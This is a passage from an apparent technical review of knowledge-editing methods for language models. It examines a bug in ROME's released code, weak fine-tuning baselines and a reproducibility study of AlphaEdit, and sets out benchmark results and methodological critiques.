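Even in the last row, the output for the bare prompt changes by the required amount, since 600 × 0.01 = 6. But the output for an unrelated input with key (1, 1) changes by 600, compared with 2 under the paper's equation.

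### One edit that breaks the model

Several groups had already noticed that a single ROME edit could ruin a model, sometimes making it repeat one word endlessly. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch and identified which facts trigger the collapse. On GPT2-XL, the denominator in ROME's update averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for other edits. On GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

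The worst single ROME edit raised GPT2-XL's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts ordinary text less well. When the update used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity after editing any of the same facts was 71.

In nearly all the collapse cases for these two models, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so no earlier token can influence the first token's key. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT2-XL, the keys of first tokens lay on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The bare key of a first token is therefore similar to that of any other first token, but very different from the averaged key, which comes from texts where the subject follows other words.

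Llama and Mistral models mostly escape the problem because their software adds a special token at the start of every input. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, the models collapsed on the same facts. (Llama-2-7B also has 21 collapse cases of its own, in which the subject ends with a full stop. Nobody has explained these in detail.)

Collapse cases are rare. The set for GPT2-XL appears to contain 77 of CounterFact's 21,919 entries, or about one in 285. But a sequence of 100 edits to randomly chosen facts has a 30% chance of including at least one, and a sequence of 1,000 has a 97% chance.

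### What the single-edit test missed

Gupta and colleagues began with sequential editing, where ROME repeatedly collapsed at unpredictable points. They made thousands of separate edits and found a cluster with unusually large weight changes. The method's mathematics did not explain the cluster, so they checked the code.

They then tested two repairs. r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as in the paper's equation, and p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere. The scores below are harmonic means of reliability, generalization and locality over 5,000 CounterFact edits, with the two-answer rule.

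| Version | GPT2-XL, single edits | GPT-J, single edits | GPT-J, sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 89.35 | 89.32 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 89.18 | 92.22 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 87.15 | 91.42 | 75.64 |

The faulty code ranked first on GPT2-XL when each edit started from a fresh model. In that protocol, an edit that ruins the model affects only one of the 5,000 results, while in sequential editing it affects the results for all earlier and later edits too. After 5,000 sequential edits, the faulty code scored 62% on reliability, 59% on generalization and 52% on locality. Choosing at random between the old answer and the new one would score 50% on each.

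The 2022 paper contains an early example of the same oversight. Meng and colleagues kept the random text because ROME scored 89.2 with it and 86.1 without it. Without the text, the averaged key and the bare key are the same, so the variant they rejected should not have had the mismatch.

Sequential editing with the corrected code, r-ROME, still does considerable damage to the model. On GPT-J, locality was 80.6% for single edits but 59.5% after 5,000 sequential edits, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's general abilities also decline.

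### Where the repaired version fails

In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested the same repair as r-ROME under the name C-ROME. It kept the models intact in the collapse cases, but most of those edits failed. Reliability was 5% on GPT2-XL, 31% on GPT-J and 19% on Llama-2-7B, compared with typically more than 90% on other facts.

In the example above, the paper's equation changes W by (2, 0), which raises the output by 6 for the averaged key but by only 0.02 for the bare key (0.01, 3). The edit therefore changes the weights but has almost no effect on a prompt that opens with the subject.

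Yang and colleagues therefore put random text in front of the test prompts for these facts as well. Reliability rose to 100% on GPT2-XL and GPT-J and to 91% on Llama-2-7B. This supports their diagnosis, but the fix is awkward because users would have to add irrelevant text before some of their questions. Generalization also stayed low, between 17% and 33%.

p-ROME should do better on the bare prompt because it works with the bare key, but neither group reports its results on the collapse cases alone. It may have a different problem there. If the keys of first tokens are nearly identical, a change fitted to one of them will probably affect the first token of every text.

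### Which version recent papers use

Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit to adopt the corrected code, in a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. They added it as a separate method, r-ROME, and kept the old one. EasyEdit still lists both in 2026, so researchers who select "ROME" presumably get the uncorrected code. The maintainers also fixed "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT in November 2024, but did not describe the bugs in the announcement. The library's published results for Llama-2-7B include ROME but not r-ROME.

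Papers from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that the correction has spread. ROME is a baseline or test case for sequential editing in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), *EvoEdit* (2025), *HoReN* (2026) and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). All four cite the 2022 paper when describing ROME, and none mentions the correction there. The experiments may have used corrected code anyway, but readers can't tell.

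EvoEdit's success rates for ROME on GPT2-XL look suspicious. At 54.6%, 51.2% and 52.7%, they are close to the roughly 50% that the original code reached on GPT-J. Such rates would be expected from a collapsed model, but they don't prove that the mismatch between code and equation caused the collapse. Gupta and colleagues give no comparable figures for r-ROME on GPT2-XL, so we can't say how much of EvoEdit's lead over ROME would remain against r-ROME.

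The fault may also have affected explanations of why sequential editing fails. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) bases its analysis mainly on ROME and attributes the loss of general abilities to noise that builds up in the edited weight matrix. Oversized weight changes caused by the fault would look similar. If the experiments used the original code on GPT2-XL or GPT-J, some of this noise may come from the fault.

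Checking a baseline against published numbers would not necessarily catch this fault. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) ran ROME through EasyEdit and compared the results with the library's published ones. Reliability on ZsRE with Llama-2-7B was 0.962, compared with EasyEdit's 0.925, and the researchers took the similarity as evidence that they were using the method correctly. This check can reveal mistakes in their own setup, but both sets of results come from the same library and use a model that rarely triggers the fault.

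Researchers are more likely to look for a bug when the scores are bad. *CounterMoral* (2026), a dataset for editing moral judgements, dropped MEND after unexpectedly poor results, which it attributed to a likely error in the library. It kept ROME, which it ran on GPT2-XL with EasyEdit's default layer.

If a paper reported better sequential editing than "ROME" on GPT2-XL or GPT-J, the improvement may therefore have come from a bug in the ROME code. This explanation is much weaker for Llama models, which add a start token. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues found that ROME also scored close to zero after sequential edits on models that do this. The more likely reason there is that many small changes add up, since Meng and colleagues built ROME to insert one fact. An improvement over ROME on these models may be real, but it is weak evidence of how the new method compares with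 MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

### Released code or described method

There are good reasons to run a baseline's code exactly as released. That code produced the published results, and it is what other people download. Leaving it unchanged also limits how much a competitor can interfere with the baseline, since someone who corrects one line might make other supposed corrections that worsen the method.

The paper may also describe more than one method. Meng and colleagues describe the random text as 50 snippets of 2 to 10 tokens in the main text but as 20 snippets of 5 or 10 tokens in the appendix, so someone working only from the paper would have to choose between them.

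The argument for comparing against the method as described is that papers usually make claims about methods. If researchers claim that their update rule preserves knowledge better than ROME's, they should test the rule in ROME's published equation, without the mismatch in the code. Readers who want to build on the better method would fix the bug first.

For ROME, the second argument seems stronger. The published derivation shows which key belongs in the equation, the corrected code is public, and the difference is more than 20 points on the task that most of these papers study. The answer would be less clear if the code's departure from the paper improved the results, because the authors may have left a useful step out of the description. In that case, the released code would be the fairer baseline.

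Researchers can also run both versions, using the released code to check whether their setup reproduces the published single-edit scores and r-ROME as the baseline for sequential editing. They can report results for single-token subjects separately, because r-ROME often fails on them. Meng and colleagues report about two seconds per edit on GPT2-XL, so 5,000 extra edits would take less than three hours, plus testing time.

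## Fine-tuning as a weak baseline

ROME's code contained a mistake. The problem with fine-tuning, the baseline that editing papers beat most often, was less clear-cut. For years, researchers ran it in a form that hardly anyone would use to train a model for another purpose, and that form spread from paper to paper through shared code.

### FT-L and FT-M

Most fine-tuning baselines in editing papers are one of two variants. One of them, FT-L, is based on a 2020 proposal by Zhu and colleagues to fine-tune a model on new facts while limiting how much any single weight can change. Meng and colleagues used FT-L as a baseline for ROME. It trains part of a single layer, selected with the same analysis used to choose where ROME edits.

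Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that FT-L also trains only on the last token of the new answer. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and we again treat each word as one token, the model receives the prompt plus "Massachusetts Institute of" and learns to continue with "Technology", which it would almost certainly have done anyway. It is not trained to begin the answer with "Massachusetts" rather than "Illinois", which is the purpose of the edit. This problem does not arise with a one-token answer such as "Paris".

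However, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) lists FT-L's reliability for single edits of GPT2-XL as 99.1% on CounterFact and 92.3% on ZsRE. Many ZsRE answers have several tokens, so code that trained only on the last one could hardly have reached 92.3%. Either the code changed between papers, or the description by Yang and colleagues is too simple.

FT-M trains on every token of the answer and none of the prompt, which is closer to ordinary practice. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 survey, and several of them also wrote EasyEdit, the shared library that offers both FT-L and FT-M. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and measured a reliability of 0.0% for FT-L and 75.3% for FT-M.

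Yet recent papers still use FT-L. *FABLE* (2026), on editing longer passages of text, uses it as the only fine-tuning baseline. *DSCA* (2026), on models that also process images, takes its FT-L and FT-M figures from tables in earlier papers. *LadderEdit* (2026) calls fine-tuning a "simple lower-bound baseline".

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, also use FT-L as their only fine-tuning baseline. After about 3,000 edits to a Llama model, the model edited with FT-L gave the new answer in 3.5% of cases when generating text freely, compared with 83.0% for their own method, GLIME. But GLIME is itself a form of fine-tuning, so this result compares two fine-tuning recipes. GLIME trains five layers (a choice it takes from EasyEdit) by gradient descent on each new answer, with extra loss terms that protect the model's other behaviour.

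Sharing one implementation makes scores easier to compare. But if ten papers beat the same FT-L code, they provide much weaker evidence about fine-tuning than ten independent findings would.

### Two changes in 2024

Gangadhar and Stratos challenged the consensus early. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 edits together, using LoRA, and changed two things.

The first was the objective. Plain fine-tuning maximises the probability of the whole sentence, so for "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" the model also learns to write "The mother tongue of". Gangadhar and Stratos masked the prompt. With π for the prompt and o for the answer, they minimised

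−Σ log p(o | π)

The second change was to the data in that sum. For each requested edit, the data also included 20 random facts that the edit should not change, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago", and 15 copies of the edit with random text in front. Other editing methods already used such copies in some form. In total, there were 360,000 training texts for 10,000 edits.

The scores below are harmonic means of reliability, generalization and locality, under each dataset's own rule.

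| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| Mask the prompt | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| Also add copies with random text | 56.1 | 63.7 |
| Also add unedited facts | 62.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 |

On ZsRE, masking alone was enough to outperform MEMIT. On CounterFact, most of the gain came from the unedited facts, which raised locality from 38.0% to 72.0%. For single edits of GPT2-XL, a similar recipe scored higher than ROME on ZsRE (51.4 vs. 47.9) but lower on CounterFact (83.1 vs. 89.2).

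Gangadhar and Stratos's 0.7-point lead over MEMIT on CounterFact is weaker than it looks, because they copied MEMIT's results from its original paper and their fine-tuned model wrote badly after editing. A measure of the variety in its text fell from 622 to 352, compared with 620 for MEMIT. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised the measure to 609 but lowered the editing score to 84.8, a point below MEMIT's.

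Fine-tuning also uses unedited facts that MEMIT does not get. These facts came from the dataset's training split, so they resemble the facts in the locality test. Gangadhar and Stratos gave such facts to one specialised editor, SWEA⊕OS, and its score did not improve. However, that editor already receives the subject of each edit, so it had little to learn from them.

### One edit to completion, or repeated passes

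Yang and colleagues, who share their lead authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, looked for the cause in the order of training. They read the existing code and found that fine-tuning baselines usually worked as follows:

1. Take the first edit and train on it repeatedly until the model has learned it.
2. Move to the next edit and do the same.
3. Never return to an earlier edit.

They call this depth-first. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It shuffles the whole set and passes over it several times, taking one step on each example or small batch. The depth-first order imitates a stream of edit requests, but it also lets each new edit overwrite the previous ones, with no later pass to restore them.

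To test this, they switched the order and kept everything else the same, including the batch size of one. The results below are for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits, scored with WILD. Capability is the average score on five general tasks, including mathematics and translation, and was 57.3 before editing. AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA are variants of LoRA.

| Method | Reliability, depth-first | Reliability, breadth-first | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first |
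|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 | 1.0 | 57.1 | 57.4 |

This is strong evidence for FT-M and AdaLoRA, because only one thing changed and the reliability gains also appear on Mistral and Qwen models and on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues also split the 1,000 edits into five groups and tracked each group's score during training. Under depth-first training, the early groups started high and declined as later groups were trained, while under breadth-first training all five rose together.

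Yang (2026) sums this up in the paper's ICLR conference slides as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion". That description fits FT-M, but correcting the order did not help FT-L, which stayed at zero, or RoseLoRA, which the paper describes as allowing too few weights to change. Papers that used FT-L would therefore still have had a weak baseline with the correct order.

Breadth-first FT-M still did serious damage, with capability at 39.3 instead of 57.3. Computing each step from a batch of edits remedied this by averaging out the erratic effects of single examples. With larger batches, FT-M's capability rose above AdaLoRA's, though its generalization fell slightly.

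### Choosing where to train

FT-M took its layer from locate-then-edit methods, and Yang and colleagues doubted that this was the best place to fine-tune. They considered five options in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, or 160 locations in total: the whole layer, the attention part, the small network that ROME treats as a store of facts, and each of two matrices within that network. They fine-tuned each location separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits and ran the same kind of search on the other two models.

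The models learned the edits nearly perfectly at almost every fine-tuning location. Generalization was best in early layers, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, while capability held up best in later layers and when only one matrix changed. The researchers prioritized capability and chose one matrix in layer 22 for Llama, all of layer 23 for Mistral, and one matrix in layer 6 for Qwen.

They call the result LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. In general, they recommend training a single matrix late in the model, but of their own three choices, only the one for Llama follows this advice.

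### Six rivals, 100,000 edits and a 72B model

Yang and colleagues then compared LocFT-BF with MEMIT, RECT, WISE, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, using 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. RECT limits a locate-then-edit change to the most important weights, and UltraEdit computes its changes with light linear algebra. The table shows the reliability of LocFT-BF under WILD, then that of the best competing method.

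| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 99.0 / 66.7 (RLEdit) | 98.9 / 40.4 (UltraEdit) | 98.9 / 54.6 (RLEdit) |
| CounterFact | 99.7 / 94.3 (AlphaEdit) | 99.7 / 57.6 (UltraEdit) | 99.7 / 68.4 (MEMIT) |
| WikiBigEdit | 98.9 / 72.7 (UltraEdit) | 98.9 / 60.8 (RLEdit) | 99.4 / 74.2 (UltraEdit) |

LocFT-BF's average lead is 33.7 points, and it also generalized best in six of the nine cases. Its worst result was on CounterFact with Qwen, where it scored 11.8% and MEMIT scored 40.9%. CounterFact's rephrasings open with irrelevant text, and MEMIT trains on similar prompts. When Yang and colleagues also trained LocFT-BF with five random openings per edit, its score rose to 44.9%, and it took the lead on all three models.

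The models mostly kept their general ability. Yang's slides appear to report a loss of at most 0.33% in all settings. That matches the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points.

The 100,000 edits and the 72B model, which the paper's abstract mentions together, come from separate experiments. The 100,000 edits were all from ZsRE and were applied to the Llama and Qwen models with seven to eight billion parameters. Reliability stayed near perfect, but generalization declined. Models edited with the two competing methods in that test, RLEdit and UltraEdit, lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

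After 1,000 edits, the 72B model's reliability was 98.6% or 99.3%, depending on the rule used to carry over the choice of layer from the 7B model, and its capability fell by about one point. The researchers tested the competing methods only on models up to 14B, where RLEdit and UltraEdit scored between 9% and 34%, also with layer choices carried over from the 7B model. Changing the carry-over rule raised RLEdit's score from 8.9% to 30.5%, so a proper search for the best layers might have raised it further.

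### How equal the tuning was

According to the paper's appendix, Yang and colleagues tuned only the batch size for each competing method and took the other settings from its official code. This is better than no tuning, but far less than a search over 160 locations. The search also used both ZsRE, one of the three test sets, and three of the five tasks that make up the capability score.

Almost all of the 160 settings scored close to 100 on reliability, so picking the best one could have inflated that result only slightly and cannot explain a 30-point lead. Generalization and capability varied much more with location, so the ZsRE results on those two measures probably overstate LocFT-BF's performance somewhat.

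Results on data that played no part in the search support this reading. Yang and colleagues kept the same locations for CounterFact and WikiBigEdit. They also added 930 medical edits, on which LocFT-BF scored about 98% on all three models, while the best competing method scored between 45% and 71%. Finally, they tested 1,000 QAEdit questions on a Qwen model with a different architecture, using a default location. Reliability was 96.3%, but generalization was only 40.7%.

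They then rebuilt their method in LlamaFactory, a widely used training library, and repeated the main comparison. Reliability fell by up to four points but was still higher than every rival's. Generalization on CounterFact with Llama, however, rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. They suggest that details such as averaging the loss over tokens instead of over examples caused the increase. This 38-point gap between two versions of one method by the same people is larger than LocFT-BF's generalization lead over the runner-up anywhere in the main comparison. Anyone who uses LocFT-BF as a baseline will have to specify which version they ran.

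The same library let them test fine-tuning all the weights. They call the damage catastrophic, and it was large for Llama and Mistral. But Qwen lost no capability on ZsRE and generalized better than it did with LocFT-BF (84.7% versus 75.7%), so the case for training a single location depends on the model.

### Access to earlier edits

A more serious objection is that the methods don't have the same access to the edits. Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once and revisits each one several times. Many editors are designed for a setting where edits arrive over time and earlier ones are no longer available. *HiEdit* (2026), for example, tests 8,000 edits with one fact per edit. Yang and colleagues describe their test as lifelong editing and refer to "100K sequential edits", but being able to revisit the first edit after seeing the last makes the problem easier.

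They reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that breadth-first training can take in sequential updates incrementally. The first point is persuasive for many uses. A company that corrects its model could collect corrections for a day, and a list of 100,000 short facts takes very little storage.

The second half depends on what happens to the old edits. One option is to start again from the original model and train on everything so far. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit on Llama, so 3,000 edits take about 14 minutes. If they arrive 100 at a time and the user retrains on the full list each time, the total is about three and a half hours. If they arrive singly and each has to work at once, it is about two weeks. (The LlamaFactory version, at 0.04 seconds, would need two days.)

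Training only on the new edits takes less compute, but each batch can then overwrite earlier ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that the performance of fine-tuning, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often collapsed to near zero over 20,000 edits in batches of 100, while RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly remained stable. That fine-tuning baseline may differ from LocFT-BF, but a stream of small batches is the setting where LocFT-BF most needs testing.

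GLIME applies edits one by one but stores some of them, and retrains on three stored edits at each step. Its 83% result suggests that fine-tuning can handle a stream of edits if it revisits a few earlier ones, although GLIME's other protective terms may explain part of that result.

Equal access can also mean giving the competing methods all the edits at once. MEMIT can process them in one calculation, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that it performed best that way on Llama-3. In the 2024 comparison by Gangadhar and Stratos, fine-tuning and MEMIT both had all 10,000 edits at once and nearly tied on CounterFact. That comparison used more lenient scoring and an older model, so it's hard to say how much of LocFT-BF's much larger lead over MEMIT comes from unequal access.

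### Reruns by other groups

A result in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the older view that fine-tuning is a weak baseline. The paper covers models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. On the KAMEL dataset, constrained fine-tuning and an adapted MEMIT both reached 60% reliability, but fine-tuning generalized to 21% of rephrasings and MEMIT to 36%. Locality was similar, at 18% and 12%. Part of the generalization gap may again come from training on varied prompts, which closed the gap on CounterFact for LocFT-BF.

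Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) provide a more direct test in *KLOD*. They compared LocFT-BF, using its published layers, with their own fine-tuning method, KLOD, on 3,000 edits. KLOD stops training on an answer once its probability reaches a threshold (0.85 in the main tests) and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all other words. Reliability here is scored word by word, and locality measures how well the edited model preserves the unedited model's predictions. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

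| Method | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact locality | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| FT-M | 0.7 | 0.7 | 48.8 | 8.1 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 63.5 | 35.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 99.9 | 51.2 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 99.9 | 86.5 |

The rerun confirms that LocFT-BF learns nearly every edit and that FT-L and FT-M poorly represent fine-tuning. But on CounterFact, LocFT-BF preserved almost none of the predictions about other subjects, fewer than UltraEdit or AlphaEdit did. The original paper could not have shown this failure because Yang and colleagues had replaced locality with capability, which they considered more rigorous. They had some reason to distrust the usual locality scores, but tests of mathematics and translation don't show whether a model that learned a new employer for Leonardo Balada now gives the same one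 for Carlo Rovelli.

Even the capability results did not fully replicate. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss after 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3 (57.3 to 57.1). Jeong and colleagues used the same layer and the same five tasks but found a drop from 62.1 to 41.9. Both groups found practically no loss on ZsRE. A difference in batch size, learning rate or code could explain the discrepancy, and the LlamaFactory results suggest that even a small difference may be enough.

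KLOD's locality of 44.8% is a large improvement, but its generalization on this model fell to 47.4%, from 55.8% with LocFT-BF. Gangadhar and Stratos had already used a simpler remedy in 2024, mixing unedited facts into the training. LocFT-BF with those facts added would be a natural baseline for the next editing method to beat.

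## AlphaEdit rerun by others

AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that protects unedited facts by restricting the weight change, whereas fine-tuning can protect them by training on some of them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *AlphaEdit* that restricting the weight change improved existing methods by an average of 36.7%. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*. Many later papers use AlphaEdit as a baseline, and their scores for it range from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

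### Changing a layer without touching chosen facts

Like ROME, AlphaEdit treats a layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table from keys k to values Wk. MEMIT trades off errors on the new facts against errors on the facts to preserve. In AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues remove this trade-off by allowing only changes to W that don't alter the values for the preserved keys.

Let the columns of K₀ be those keys. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer's output for the preserved facts stays exactly as it was. AlphaEdit gets such a change by multiplying Δ by a projection matrix P, which it builds in three steps:

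1. It estimates K₀ from about 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia.
2. It computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and the eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along it. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key points even slightly in that direction.
3. It collects the directions with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of a matrix Û and sets P = ÛÛᵀ.

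For example, suppose keys have two components, the layer's output is a single number, and all preserved keys lie along the first axis. An edit has to raise the output by 6 for the key (3, 1). The smallest change to W that does this is (1.8, 0.6). AlphaEdit can change W only along the second axis, so it needs (0, 6) if we ignore its penalty on large changes.

| Key | Output change, no projection | Output change, with projection |
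|---|---|---|
| New fact (3, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Preserved fact (1, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Fact missing from the sample (1, 0.5) | 2.1 | 3 |

The projection leaves the preserved fact unchanged, but the unsampled fact changes more than it would without the projection. If the new fact's key were (3, 0), no permitted change could edit the new fact.

For a batch of new facts with keys K₁ and desired values V₁, AlphaEdit minimises

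‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited in earlier batches. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT's formula for sequential editing is the same as AlphaEdit's, except that it omits P and uses K₀K₀ᵀ instead of the identity matrix I. This is why Fang and colleagues describe their method as one extra line of code.

### What the guarantee covers

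The proof applies to the sampled facts, and only if the eigenvalues are exactly zero. In practice they rarely are, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. Each edit therefore slightly changes the output for preserved facts.

Earlier edits get weaker protection because the last term of the objective only penalises changes to them, although Fang and colleagues write that previously updated knowledge remains unaffected. As edits accumulate, they must also share the same limited set of unused directions.

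The guarantee also gives little assurance about facts outside the sample. In the original experiments, 2,000 CounterFact edits lowered Llama3-8B's locality from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the wrong answer became more probable than the correct one for about one in five of the prompts about other subjects. In the stricter locality test by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit preserved fewer first tokens on ZsRE than MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

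Fang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on 1,000 factual prompts before and after editing, and found little shift in its overall distribution. This is a weaker result than showing that each fact was preserved, because the activity for individual prompts can change even when the overall distribution does not.

### The rerun on the original models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code, changing it only as needed to resolve software dependencies. They followed the original protocol of 2,000 edits in batches of 100, with each dataset's own scoring rule. Each cell below gives the original score, then the rerun score.

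| Model and dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, CounterFact | 98.90 / 99.25 | 94.22 / 93.40 | 67.88 / 68.96 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 99.50 / 99.50 | 93.95 / 94.60 | 66.39 / 66.05 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 99.75 / 99.80 | 96.38 / 96.05 | 75.48 / 75.70 |
| Llama3-8B, ZsRE | 94.47 / 94.45 | 91.13 / 90.68 | 32.55 / 32.93 |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 94.81 / 93.05 | 86.11 / 83.99 | 25.88 / 25.97 |
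| GPT-J, ZsRE | 99.79 / 99.62 | 96.00 / 95.54 | 28.29 / 28.57 |

The largest difference between the original and rerun results is 2.1 points, so the replication succeeded. However, rerunning the same code would also repeat any mistake in it, as happened with ROME.

### Text scores that were low before any edit

Two other scores, both based on text that the model writes about the edited subject, did not replicate. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences and falls when the text repeats itself. Consistency compares the words in the text with those in a Wikipedia article about the new answer. The rerun's fluency was 8% to 16% lower than the original's, and its consistency was far lower.

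| Model | Unedited, original | Unedited, rerun | Edited, original | Edited, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.14 | 3.55 | 32.40 | 3.44 |
| GPT2-XL | 31.88 | 2.89 | 39.38 | 2.57 |
| GPT-J | 29.74 | 14.90 | 42.08 | 15.44 |

Most of the gap already exists in the unedited models, so AlphaEdit can't be its main cause. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the repository's text-generation function, generate_fast(). A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read to avoid recomputing them. generate_fast() handles several prompts together and starts from the length of the shortest one, which may misalign the stored results for the longer prompts and produce incoherent text.

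When the researchers rerunning AlphaEdit switched to a standard generation function and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values. The edited models still scored low and wrote incoherently, and the researchers could not tell whether another fault in the code or the editing itself was responsible. They report no figures for this test.

They nevertheless describe a "structural output collapse" in their conclusion, which results from other groups make unlikely for Llama-3. After the same number of CounterFact edits, Liu and colleagues' model still produced exactly the new answer in 95.6% of cases. Yang and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, and the model's average score on general tasks fell only from 57.3 to 54.7. Those tasks include mathematics problems and translation, which a model that could no longer write coherently would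 fail.

A fault in generate_fast() is also an incomplete explanation if Fang and colleagues used the same function, since they got 24.14 for the unedited Llama3-8B. A newer version of some underlying library may have changed how the function behaves, but nobody has tested this.

### Five newer models

The official repository included settings only for the models in the paper. To test five others, Suresh and Hariharan derived settings by rule, choosing layers at roughly 15% to 30% of each model's depth. The table shows scores before and after 2,000 edits.

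| Model | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact locality | ZsRE reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 87.1 → 66.5 | 32.7 → 92.9 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.3 → 91.7 | 85.1 → 60.0 | 29.9 → 88.0 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 54.5 → 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 86.1 → 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |

The study attributes the failure on Phi-3 to its architecture, which stores several weight matrices side by side as one. This is unlikely to be the cause, because joining matrices this way doesn't change the result of multiplying by them, and because AlphaEdit edits a matrix that Phi-3 keeps separate.

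The scoring probably failed on Phi-3. On CounterFact, an unedited model should usually give the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The other unedited models favored the false answer in only 8% to 22% of cases, but Phi-3 did so in 46%. As a check, Suresh and Hariharan had Phi-3 complete "The capital of France is". It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, even though it wrote fluent and factually coherent text when generating freely. Their diagnostics show that the tokenizer split "Paris" into two tokens, the first of which appears to be a bare space. A model that normally writes "Paris" as one token would give that two-token sequence almost no probability, and the same applies to "Berlin". If so, the Phi-3 results can't be used to judge AlphaEdit.

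Suresh and Hariharan found and fixed a scoring error of this kind on Gemma-2. The tokenizer put a start token before each answer, so the code scored the wrong token. After the correction, the unedited model's score was 0.20 for "Paris" and 0.0001 for the alternative, but the edits still failed.

They trace the failure to a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies to the edited layer's output. AlphaEdit computes the weight change as if this step were absent, so the edit may end up the wrong size. This is a reasonable explanation for edits that fail, but it does not explain the damage to other facts, because normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

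The eigenvalue cut-off might explain the damage. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the size of the keys, so a fixed cut-off of 0.01 has a different effect in each model. In a model with small keys, many directions that carry knowledge could be counted as unused. Suresh and Hariharan describe how they chose the layers but don't mention adjusting the cut-off.

The original paper already contained a sign that results vary by model. Fang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on phi-1.5, an older and smaller relative of Phi-3, and measured a reliability of 70.8. They presented this as a success because the two competing methods in the test scored lower.

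### 5,000 and 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits. The rerun extended the sequence to 10,000, with the following reliability on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

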